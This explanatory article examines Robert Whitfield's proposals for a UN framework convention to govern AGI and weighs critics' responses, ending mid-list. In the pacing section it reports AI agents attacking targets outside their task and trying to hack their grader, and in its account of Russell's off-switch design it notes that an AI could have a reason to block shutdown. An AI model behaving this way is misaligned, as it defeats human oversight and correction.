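# Robert Whitfield's case for global institutions to govern artificial general intelligence

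## Who is Robert Whitfield, and which organisations does he speak for?

Robert Whitfield argues that only global governance can control artificial intelligence (AI), because AI crosses borders. He says this governance must be in place before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across a wide range of fields.

Whitfield is a former Airbus executive who now chairs a small British charity, the One World Trust. He summarised his argument in *The Regulation Tortoise and the AI Hare* (2023), an opinion article for the news agency IPS, where he distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, which is AI vastly more capable than humans. The Trust has not always used the terms as he does. A research idea it offered to London students in 2024, which appears in Students' Union UCL's *One World Trust*, describes AGI as having the potential to exceed both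 human capability and human control. That is closer to what Whitfield calls superintelligence. The difference affects any timetable, because rules needed before AI equals humans have to arrive sooner than rules needed before AI far surpasses them.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, duties and institutions first and leaves detailed rules to later protocols. The usual example is the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement followed. A regime complex is a set of overlapping treaties and bodies that govern one subject. In the 2021 article *Engaging with AI Global Governance*, Whitfield wrote that states had built a regime complex around the climate convention and asked where the equivalent for AI was.

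### Career and posts

Whitfield came to AI from international business and environmental governance. One World Trust's *Our People* describes him as a former Senior Vice President of Airbus Industrie, the European aircraft consortium that later became the company Airbus. He then took a master's degree in environmental policy. According to the biography under his 2021 article, he had by then worked on environmental solutions and global governance for more than twenty years. Neither biography lists any technical work on AI. He draws much of his model for governing AI from the climate treaties.

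Whitfield holds three posts relevant to the subject. He chairs the One World Trust, and *Trustees ONE WORLD TRUST*, its entry in the Charity Commission's official register, dates his appointment to January 2014. He also chairs the Transnational Working Group on AI (the working group) of the World Federalist Movement, an international association of groups that campaign for democratic world institutions. Finally, he convenes the Global AI Governance Alliance, or GAIGANow, which the movement co-founded.

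The last two titles appear in a November 2025 release from the World Federalist Movement, *World Federalist Congress promotes global governance measures to meet challenges of today* (2025). He most likely still holds both posts, since both bodies remained active the following summer. *Advancing identification of large-scale and high-impact AI risks* (2026), a programme entry from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists a working group session for 7 July 2026. Maria João Rodrigues (2026), a former Portuguese minister, took part in an alliance panel on 29 July.

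### World federalism

World federalism is the view that democratic world institutions with legal authority should handle problems no state can solve alone, while states keep control of their internal affairs. The statement of principles in the World Federalist Movement's *About us* requires these institutions to have enough authority to make and enforce law within their jurisdictions. Subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level of government able to deal with a problem should do so, determines how wide those jurisdictions are. Most matters therefore stay with towns, regions or states.

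World federalism involves more than cooperation between governments. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, many treaties let them leave, and citizens rarely elect anyone to the bodies that run them. In a world federation, states would agree to live under common law in their dealings with each other, and people as well as governments would have representatives. Keith Best, who then chaired the movement's executive committee and is now a trustee of the One World Trust, wrote in *What is world federalism?* in 2001 that world federalism goes beyond global governance. He pointed to two practical aims, a parliamentary assembly at the UN alongside the General Assembly of states, and the International Criminal Court. The court, which can try individuals for war crimes and genocide, is probably the closest to a federalist institution that the movement has helped create.

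It also calls for something less than a single world state. Best rejects a "global superstate" and a president of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of federalism describes how independent states may pool sovereign powers in certain domains to gain something they could not get alone, such as security. Federations of this kind, such as the United States and Switzerland, typically limit the central government's power, while a centralised world state would have no such built-in limit.

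Some old objections to world government also apply to world federalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the best known to Immanuel Kant, who feared that laws would weaken as a government ruled a wider area, and that a universal monarchy would turn into despotism and then anarchy. For the world as it was, Kant preferred a federation of peoples that would protect each state's freedom without acquiring the powers of a state. World federalists want stronger institutions that can enforce law, and they answer the fear of tyranny with subsidiarity and democratic accountability. These principles limit a world institution on paper, but it is harder to say whether anyone could enforce the limits once the institution had real power.

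Jean-Jacques Rousseau doubted that sovereigns would ever give up power willingly. He thought only a revolution could create a federation of Europe, and wondered whether that revolution would do more harm than the federation could prevent. Thomas Hobbes had earlier held that states could form useful leagues without any power above them, which is a reason to think a world state unnecessary.

Whitfield's proposal for governing AI is more modest than the world federalism behind it. He calls for a UN framework convention, which would be a treaty among governments. A state could sign it without wanting a world federation.

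### The World Federalist Movement

World federalists from several countries founded the World Federalist Movement at Montreux, Switzerland, in 1947. The movement's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says they did so because the invention of nuclear weapons had enabled humanity to destroy civilisation, and its survival depended on cooperation. The movement's mission today is more effective and accountable global governance that leads to democratic world federation. Its best-known success is the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, which it co-founded and convened for two decades. The coalition mobilised governments behind the court's founding treaty of 1998.

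The movement counted 48 member organisations in November 2025, along with many individual members, but the annual report names only 11 full members and 22 associated ones. The secretariat consists of consultants who work remotely, and the programme director writes that the movement can fund less than one day a week of his time. The report doesn't list Whitfield among the executive board members, so he represents the movement on AI through the working group, not as a senior officer.

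Members of the movement differ on great-power politics. Another of its working groups campaigns for an alliance of democracies, partly to help deter China from invading Taiwan. Whitfield wants China and Russia inside a UN regime for AI and regards their inclusion as the main advantage of working through the UN. The two positions are compatible in principle, though the Chinese government might disagree.

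### The One World Trust

The Trust also has its origins in the post-war period. In 1947 a group of British members of parliament led by Henry Usborne set up a cross-party Parliamentary Group for World Government. According to One World Trust's *Our Early History*, members of that group, including Clement Attlee, Winston Churchill and Harold Macmillan, started the Trust in 1951 to encourage "a greater sense of world community". For its first four decades the Trust worked mostly on education, running courses for history teachers, publishing handbooks for schools and holding summer schools on problems of world order. In the 1990s it campaigned for the International Criminal Court and for Charter 99, a call for democracy and accountability in global institutions.

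Charter 99 led to the work for which the Trust became known in the following decade, the Global Accountability Project. One World Trust's *Our Recent Projects* gives the history. A pilot report in 2003, with money from the Ford Foundation, assessed 18 organisations. The Trust then published a formal method, and from 2006 to 2008 it issued a yearly report on a new set of 30 bodies: ten intergovernmental organisations, ten international charities and campaign groups, and ten transnational corporations. It judged each on four things:

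- transparency, or how easily people inside and outside could get information;
- participation, or whether those with a stake could influence decisions;
- evaluation, or how the organisation monitored its own performance and learned from it;
- complaints, or how it received and answered them.

The Trust also did paid consultancy work for clients including Oxfam, the European Parliament, the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

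Little of this method carries over into the AI programme. The last yearly report came out six years before Whitfield's appointment. The Charity Commission's *One World Trust* records that accountability is still central to the Trust's stated purpose, but *AI Governance*, the Trust's outline of its AI work, is about catastrophic risk and the need for global regulation. It mentions neither the accountability project nor the four criteria. This is a little surprising, because the Trust once had a working procedure for comparing transnational corporations, and a handful of corporations now build the most capable AI systems. It could have used that procedure, which few other AI campaign groups have, to rank those companies.

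Money may be part of the explanation. The Charity Commission records an income of £10,626 and spending of £44,804 for the year to June 2025. The Trust has eight unpaid trustees and three volunteers. The Charity Commission's *Financial history ONE WORLD TRUST* puts income at about £200,000 in the year to June 2021, £110,000 two years later and £17,000 in the year to June 2024, when spending reached £127,000. Over the five years the Trust took in more than it spent, so it has been living on earlier income, but it cannot do so for long at the recent rate. An organisation of this size can write papers, hold webinars and send submissions to the UN, but it could hardly repeat a yearly audit of 30 global institutions.

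The Trust and the movement are also closely linked. The movement's chair, John Vlasto, and its vice-chair, Asim Butt, are trustees of the Trust, as is Best, and the Trust is an associated member of the movement. When the World Federalist Movement sent the UN the working group's proposals for the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN agreement, it named Whitfield as the contact and gave his One World Trust email address. The same recommendation from the Trust and the working group is therefore close to a single endorsement.

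### The working group and the Trust's AI projects

The movement set up the working group in 2019 as the focal point for its work on AI governance. In his 2021 account, Whitfield likened AI to nuclear power, as a technology with great potential for good or ill, and expected people to come to see AI as comparable in importance to climate change.

The members immediately disagreed about the name. Whitfield concedes that this could look like semantics but says it reflected a real division over scope. Some thought a global regime should cover only AI, while others wanted it to cover digital, emerging or disruptive technologies in general. A narrow regime may miss dangers that arise where AI meets other technologies, but a broad one has no clear boundary and gives negotiators far more to disagree about. The group postponed the decision by agreeing to start with AI and adopting a name that covered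 both views, the Transnational Working Group on the Global Governance of AI and Disruptive Technologies. The movement still used a version of this double title in 2025.

The group first mapped who then made up the AI community and which issues mattered most in AI and its governance. It used the map to plan its work, which was to monitor the field first and engage with it later. Alongside the map, the members drafted a statement of aims, then realised that it contained no argument or evidence for its claims. They wrote a full report, *Effective, Timely and Global*, in November 2020 to supply them.

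A second paper, *AI Global Governance – What are we aiming for?*, shows how easily the organisations can be confused. The World Federalist Movement's *Transnational Working Group on the Global Governance of AI* attributes it to the group's chair, while One World Trust's *AI Global Governance* presents it as a report by the Trust.

The movement describes the members as experts from around the world, from countries including Argentina, Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. All seven of these countries are in Europe or the Americas, a narrow range for a group whose case rests on including everyone. Its interviews had a somewhat wider range of speakers, including Wendell Wallach, an American scholar of machine ethics; Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired a House of Lords committee on AI; the Indian politician Manish Tewari; and the Brazilian roboticist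 Edson Prestes.

With the Trust, the group then held panels with partners around the world and surveyed participants on which aspects of AI most needed governance. One World Trust's *The Pressing Need for Effective, Timely and Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says the organisers meant to contribute the results to the UN's consultation on the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital matters including AI. People who attend a panel on AI governance are likely to favour it already, so the surveys are better evidence of participants' priorities than of wider support.

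The Trust has three AI projects. The first, on global governance, is the joint effort with the working group and includes its contacts with the UN and the Council of Europe. The second is on AI safety, above all catastrophic and existential risks. Its main activity, described in One World Trust's *AI Safety*, centred on the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Trust published blog posts beforehand, one of them prompted by worry that ministers would invite only governments and industry, and afterwards held a webinar with three specialists from research and testing organisations. The third project, on AI and work, has barely begun. In *AI and Work*, the Trust asks whether new jobs will replace those that AI takes over, and whether a world with less work would be a good one, but reports only that it is exploring the scope of the subject.

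GAIGANow is the newest of these organisations and the most ambitious in reach. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sharing the Global AI Governance Alliance*, quotes the alliance's aim of unifying a fragmented debate by bringing together campaign groups, governments, academics and civil society. In the movement's 2025 release, Whitfield said that global governance is urgent and that "Now" refers both to the immediate risks of AI and to those in the near future, particularly from advanced AI.

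## Why does he think AGI must be governed globally, and soon?

Whitfield gave his reasons for urgency in the 2023 IPS article. Regulators usually act after a product has reached the market, or after it has begun to cause harm. Whitfield thinks this regrettable for any technology, but for one that could end human existence it fails altogether, because nobody would be left to learn from the first disaster. His argument has five steps:

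1. AI capability is rising fast.
2. Without control, this progress will lead to AGI and then superintelligence, and humanity will decline and probably die out once it is no longer the most intelligent species.
3. Humanity must not knowingly run the risk of extinction.
4. Controls must therefore be in place before anyone builds advanced AI.
5. AI systems act across borders, so the controls must be global.

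The first step is an empirical claim that anyone can check against test results. The second step is also empirical, but it combines two forecasts, that progress will reach superintelligence and that superintelligence would be fatal. Someone could accept the first forecast and reject the second, and Whitfield offers little support for the second beyond the thought that humans would lose their place at the top.

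The third step is a value judgement. Whitfield attaches no probability to it, so read literally it would rule out even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, whatever the benefit. Few people would go that far. A more plausible version is that the risk from AI is too high given the benefits, but that requires estimating both.

The fourth step depends on a further empirical assumption, which Whitfield states, that people may be unable to regain control of a powerful AI once they lose it. In the fifth step, he concludes that the rules must be global because software crosses borders. That fact alone isn't enough, since national laws already cover many cross-border services, such as banking. A better reason is that a country can ban a dangerous system at home and still suffer when another country loses control of one.

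One World Trust describes the danger more broadly than Whitfield's article does. It lists loss of control, accidents and malevolence, whether civilian or military, as ways advanced AI could threaten human existence. Accidents and malevolent use could happen with systems well short of superintelligence, so someone who doubts the second step might still want controls early.

### The evidence from 2023

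For the first step, Whitfield relied mainly on the American bar exam. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had scored at around the 10th percentile of candidates, and a few months later GPT-4 reached the 90th. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which lists the scores as 213 and 298 out of 400.

The higher percentile probably overstates GPT-4's performance. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this figure roughly matches a conversion chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than the July candidates. GPT-4 scores at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and about the 62nd among first-time candidates. Among people who passed, it scores at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on essays.

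The bar exam was also the most dramatic example available. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5 on it, compared with 40 points higher on the law school admission test and no higher on the writing part of the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. Martínez still calls the improvement on the bar exam an impressive leap, so the first step of the argument still holds, though with a smaller figure.

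Whitfield's extrapolation is weaker. He wrote that another 3, 6 or 12 months of progress at the same rate would rapidly lead to a very powerful AI. But a percentile cannot keep rising at that rate, and the time between two releases doesn't show how long the second model took to develop.

Later events support the first step better than the bar exam did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Those who expected too much were mostly heads of AI companies, and they overestimated only slightly.

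Whitfield also cited two pioneers of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, who had shortened their estimates of when AGI would arrive. Yoshua Bengio now expected it in 5 to 50 years and Geoffrey Hinton in 5 to 20. Their forecasts show that recent progress surprised people who understood the technology well, but because both men were reacting to that same progress, they add little independent confirmation that it was fast.

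### The 2028 deadline

Both pioneers' ranges for the arrival of AGI began at five years, so Whitfield argued that a global regime should be fully working within that time, or by about the middle of 2028. This was a precaution, since both ranges also allowed for AGI in the 2040s.

By late 2026 the date looked much less cautious. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029. Shane Legg, another founder, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 per cent.

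According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds can achieve, including new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years later. Whitfield's definition of AGI seems closer to the minimal kind, which Legg gave an even chance of arriving by 2028, the year Whitfield's regime was due.

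Both men helped found the same company, and AI companies benefit when people believe AGI is near. As a rough correction, Todd suggests that what company leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast by the same factor would put AGI between 2028 and 2035. Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts and may not apply to this one, but even the stretched range starts close to Whitfield's date.

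### Technical solutions that may come too late

Whitfield expects governance to be only part of the solution. The technical part he describes is Beneficial AI, a design by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The AI's goal is to carry out human preferences, which it has to learn by observing people. Because it may have misread them, it has a reason to let people switch it off.

Suppose an AI estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Acting without letting the owner intervene is worth 2 on average. If the owner can switch the AI off and does so only when the action is harmful, the average rises to 6, so the AI does better by leaving the off switch alone. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing from the switch, and if it expected that the owner might press it by mistake, it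 would have a reason to block it. The safety therefore depends on the AI's uncertainty and on an owner who can recognise a harmful action in time.

Whitfield says such a system is very hard to build in practice. He thinks it was already doubtful before GPT-4 that the system would be ready in time, and that faster progress made the question critical. He cites Hinton's recommendation that half of all spending on AI research should go to safety. He also mentions limits on the computing power available to large language models such as GPT-4, which are trained on vast amounts of text. He wants technical and practical measures combined with a governance framework. If the technical work is late, governance has to hold back the most dangerous systems until that work is done.

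### Two races

In 2023 the race in Whitfield's title was between AI and its regulators. One World Trust later turned to competition among the developers themselves. It says it became increasingly clear during 2024 that two races were under way, a commercial one between technology companies and a geopolitical one between the leading AI states, and calls this "the worst possible environment" for developing high-risk products. The text is unsigned, but Whitfield joined the same debate late in 2024 in *The Narrow Path*, a London Futurists webinar on the race to AGI and the risk of extinction. Another panelist was lead author of a plan by the campaign group Control AI to keep superintelligence from being built too soon.

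The races between companies and between countries strengthen the fifth step of his argument. A company that pauses for safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that restrains its own companies may fall behind a rival country. Each might want everyone to slow down but still refuse to go first. National rules can deal with the race between companies inside one country, but only an agreement between states can deal with the race between countries.

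This competition is a reason for global rules, but it is also the main obstacle to agreeing on them. Researchers at Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, say it has stalled talks on global AI governance. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, while China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes.

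### Calls from inside the industry

*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, describes the problem in similar terms. Its 1,171 signatories were employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they feared that AI research carried out by AI could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. The Institute for Progress later counted more than 1,300 signatories.

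In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

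This is better evidence for Whitfield's second step than anything he had in 2023. It shows capable systems ignoring the limits of their task, which had previously been mostly a theoretical worry. It is still far from showing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

Amodei disagrees with Whitfield about timing, though. He says that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little from such weak models about controlling stronger ones. This is a fair objection to pausing research then, but Whitfield's article proposed a regime that would be working five years later. Governments need years to negotiate and set up such a regime, and they can do that while the models are still weak.

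They also differ over China, which Whitfield would include from the start. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company, moves to coordination among democracies and ends with global coordination as far as possible, though he says the steps may overlap. In 2023, the EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed a similar sequence of national rules, then rules among like-minded states, then the UN, and Whitfield asked whether there was time for all three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China.

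Suspicion of Amodei's proposed slowdown seems reasonable, since he heads a leading AI company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal too. This suspicion supports Whitfield's view that public institutions should set the rules. It applies less to the employees, because many of them stand to gain from fast progress.

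### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against this urgency is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It rejects the picture of AI as a humanlike agent that may escape control. In slides based on the work, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. Capability may rise quickly, but people and organisations change slowly, and they decide how much a new capability affects the world. On catastrophic risk, he says, "We have work to do but we're on track."

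Their objection to Whitfield's remedy doesn't depend entirely on that timetable. They argue that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, or defences spread across society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If one group gets hold of a powerful hacking model anyway, nonproliferation has failed, but software that engineers have already repaired is still protected.

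In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

The disagreement has since narrowed. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the normal-technology view holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, which Amodei believes has already started. Narayanan adds, however, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and favour a broad set of defences centred on resilience, with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as only one part. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe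 before slow-moving institutions had a chance to limit it.

Whitfield could reply that Narayanan and Kapoor, by their own account, describe the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Their forecast could be right about the most likely future and still leave a risk of extinction that he would not accept. Slow adoption also gives little protection against loss of control, because an AI agent can attack outside computers from inside a laboratory before any business has adopted it.

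A small chance of disaster from ungoverned AGI can't settle the matter if central control carries catastrophic risks of its own. Whitfield would have to compare the two. His case on timing is easier to defend, because states could begin with duties to report dangerous capabilities and share test results, which would be useful even if AI proved to be a normal technology. Strict limits on development could wait until the evidence for them was stronger.

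## What institutions does he propose, and could they work?

Whitfield wants a UN treaty on AI, along with new bodies to advise governments and involve the public. He and his colleagues set out the plan in a 2020 report, and he broadened it in his own 2021 paper.

### The 2020 report

The working group finished the World Federalist Movement's *Effective, Timely and Global* in November 2020. According to Whitfield's summary, the dangers it covers include manipulative social media algorithms, autonomous weapons, the loss of human skills, and a superintelligence that nobody can control.

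Several organisations were already working on rules for AI, but none of them covered the whole world. One World Trust, introducing the report, placed the Council of Europe, the European Union and UNESCO in the lead, with the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the engineers' association IEEE close behind. All of them promoted their approaches at the Athens Roundtable, which China did not attend.

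The working group recommended a UN framework convention on AI within a few years, followed by a protocol. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a UN parliament, gives a fuller version of the roadmap:

1. A world conference on AI meets in 2023, with participants from outside government as well as states.
2. The conference leads to an international negotiating committee for the convention.
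3. A panel gives the new regime scientific and policy advice, and an AI Global Authority carries out inspections, including of military AI.
4. An AI Assembly provides parliamentary oversight until a UN parliamentary assembly exists and can take over.

Democracy Without Borders credits only the convention and the protocol to the working group, so the other bodies may be its own additions. Military inspection is the most ambitious proposal. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't inspect the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers.

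### Criteria for a good regime

In a 2023 blog post, *AI Safety and the UN Security Council*, Whitfield explains that his 2021 paper, *AI Global Governance – What are we aiming for?*, describes the attributes a regime should have without prescribing its exact architecture. According to One World Trust, this was to stop minor differences from getting in the way of collaboration. It makes the plan easier to support but harder to assess, because two very different designs could be said to have the same attributes.

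The Trust later compared these attributes with a list by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who wrote about governing AI in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. In One World Trust's *Beyond the Paradox*, an unsigned reply, the Trust endorses their five principles and calls them similar to its own earlier set, for which it cites Whitfield's paper. A regime should be:

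- precautionary, so that developers have to show that their systems are safe enough;
- agile, so that the rules keep up with the technology;
- inclusive, so that developing countries and authoritarian states take part;
- impermeable, with no gaps in any country or at any stage of the supply chain;
- targeted, with a light touch for some risks and strict enforcement for others.

The Trust also calls for fairness, because international bodies have often favoured large economies. It wants every country to have access to AI and enough expertise to take part in governing it.

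Impermeability is difficult to reconcile with the climate treaties that Whitfield takes as a model. Suleyman and Bremmer point out that success on climate change depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, whereas a single AI system that escapes control could do enormous damage. If countries responsible for 90 per cent of emissions cut them by half, global emissions fall by 45 per cent even if the remaining countries do nothing. But if countries with 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power keep their most dangerous systems under control, the other 10 per cent may be enough to build one. An AI treaty that some states ignore might therefore fail to prevent a catastrophe, though partial compliance would still help with lesser harms such as deepfakes.

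### The framework convention

Suleyman and Bremmer proposed three institutions: a scientific advisory body, a mechanism for managing tensions between the major AI powers, and a Geotechnology Stability Board to respond to crises. The Trust thought all three had merit but was surprised that no treaty connected them. It wanted an overarching convention to set the objectives, commitments and institutions.

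In a submission to the UN, the World Federalist Movement named the climate convention and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as the working group's two precedents. The climate convention left emission targets for later, whereas the law of the sea convention puts most of its rules into one text of 320 articles and creates permanent institutions, including a tribunal and an authority for seabed mining.

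A treaty modelled on the climate convention would be easier to sign, but it might place no limits on AI until governments added a first protocol. One modelled on the law of the sea would contain limits from the start, but governments would have to agree on far more before anyone signed. Since Whitfield thinks time is short, his best option is probably a brief convention with a safety protocol negotiated at the same time.

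Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, developed a design of this kind for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Their convention would set shared aims and create a conference of member states, leaving most other institutions to protocols so that governments could agree quickly. The first protocol would deal with safety and sort AI systems into four tiers:

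| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common global restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build the system until safety measures improve |

Under this scheme, governments must decide how much risk they will accept, a question that Whitfield's rule against knowingly risking extinction avoids. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest looking at other dangerous industries. Nuclear plants, for example, typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. If 50 AI systems each carried that risk independently for ten years, the chance of at least one failure would be almost 5 per cent. Humanity can survive a reactor accident, so the limit for losing control of a superintelligence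 would have to be far lower. Probably no one can yet measure an AI system's risk precisely enough to apply such a limit.

The two plans also differ on membership. The Canadian protocol could start with a core group of states and become universal later, whereas Whitfield wants a process open to every country from the start. A core group could move faster and agree on stricter rules, but latecomers would have to accept rules that others had written, and China might refuse for that reason.

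### Why the UN, and why China and Russia?

In his article for IPS, Whitfield considered basing the regime in the G7, a group of rich democracies, instead of the UN. He conceded that the G7 would be more nimble, but it lacks global legitimacy, leaves out most countries and has no input from civil society. The UN would try to include everyone. China has one of the two strongest AI sectors, so a regime without it would miss much of the technology it was meant to control. The Trust argues that Russia matters too, because it has formidable technical skills and has used technology for political purposes, and extends the argument to North Korea.

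Whitfield may have conceded too much about the G7, since a small membership does not guarantee speed, even among allies. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the G7 rejected it the following year, as *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) recounts. The negotiations then moved to the OECD.

Some people worry that constructive talks with authoritarian governments would imply approval of their human rights records. Whitfield accepts that the differences with these governments are large but thinks AI is too serious for those differences to prevent an agreement. This seems right for a safety treaty, since the United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union during the Cold War without endorsing its political system.

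It is harder to know whether the great powers would agree to anything demanding. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) announced a study that describes AI as a rare opportunity for practical cooperation based on shared interests. That supports Whitfield's claim that the two countries share some views. But governments that agree on the dangers can still refuse to let inspectors into their data centres.

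### A forum and a scientific panel

Whitfield would start with a forum, which governments could set up before they agree on a treaty. His model is the Internet Governance Forum, a UN gathering where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy as equals. The AI forum would discuss principles and decide which aspects of AI most urgently need global rules. It would then work with the UN's advisory body on AI to draw up a roadmap, with firm dates, to the convention.

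One World Trust's *How the IGF Has Worked So Far* reviews the record of the original Internet Governance Forum. The forum has built a community of experts who share a common language, and it has inspired national and regional versions. But it cannot bind anyone, and many governments don't send representatives to meetings that make no decisions. Only one head of state took part in 2020. David Souter, a regular participant, says that people who disagree with the prevailing view of internet governance tend to stay away. The scholar Milton Mueller argues that governments accepted the forum because it gave critics an official place to complain without doing much harm to the status quo.

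Mueller's point should seriously worry Whitfield, because a government that dislikes the idea of a treaty could support the forum instead. The Trust sees the forum as a first step that could help countries agree on definitions, and says the forum would need closer ties to the UN to be effective. The case for a separate body has also weakened since the Trust made it in 2021. The Internet Governance Forum began work on AI in 2023, according to its *IGF Policy Network on AI*, and the UN has since made that forum permanent, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026).

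The scientific panel would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which publishes a full assessment roughly every six or seven years. One World Trust says an AI panel would have to report much more often. This part of the plan has proved practical. The Bletchley summit of November 2023 commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, which the Trust called AI's equivalent of the climate panel, and an interim version came out in May 2024. But a fast report may carry less political weight. Governments approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line, which takes time but makes the findings harder for them to disown.

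The Trust also wants these institutions to be independent, which it takes to mean open to valid input from companies and governments but free from improper influence. It asks for a detailed plan for this but doesn't supply one. Whitfield would give AI companies a voice because of their expertise, and include academics and civil society to balance them. Those groups may not be able to do so if only the companies can examine their most advanced systems. An independent panel would need its own access to the models and enough money to hire people who understand them.

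### One convention or many institutions?

Critics of a central body doubt that one organisation could handle every field AI affects. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that the UN should update its existing institutions instead of creating a global agency, because the problems AI poses differ so much between fields. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expects a regime complex of several institutions with different members. It thinks that some tasks may need new bodies, but that governments will more often have to extend the powers of existing ones.

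Distributed governance has advantages. Aviation regulators know more about aircraft than a general AI agency would. If one institution fails, others can carry on, whereas a badly designed central body might be very hard to replace. Its disadvantages are that companies and states can look for the weakest rules, and that dangers no existing agency covers, probably including loss of control over an advanced AI, may go unregulated.

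Whitfield's plan is closer to the critics' than it first appears. The Trust also expects a regime complex and wants to use existing UN agencies, though it complains that they collaborate badly. It would add a convention to connect them. A reasonable compromise would reserve that convention for the most dangerous systems and leave medical AI, for example, to health regulators. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and recommended watching whether the separate institutions organised themselves or proved inadequate.

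### Enforcement

The Trust admits that enforcement is weak in too many treaties. The law of the sea convention, one of the working group's two models, is an example. In 2016 a tribunal under the convention ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China rejected the ruling. The United States has never ratified the convention.

States can also weaken a treaty while writing it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject, but Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects its exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so a UN convention with the same exemptions would not cover most of the work it is mainly meant to govern.

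The UN's one strong enforcement tool is the Security Council's power to impose sanctions that bind every member state. But China, Russia and the United States can each veto them. Whitfield says the Council is not the governance structure that AI needs.

The Trust therefore points to a different approach, jurisdictional certification, which Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify states whose laws and regulators met them. Each state would regulate its own companies. Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states inputs such as advanced chips.

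Suppose a company builds a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a country that has stayed outside the convention. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The country has no certificate, so certified states refuse to import the model or services that run on it.
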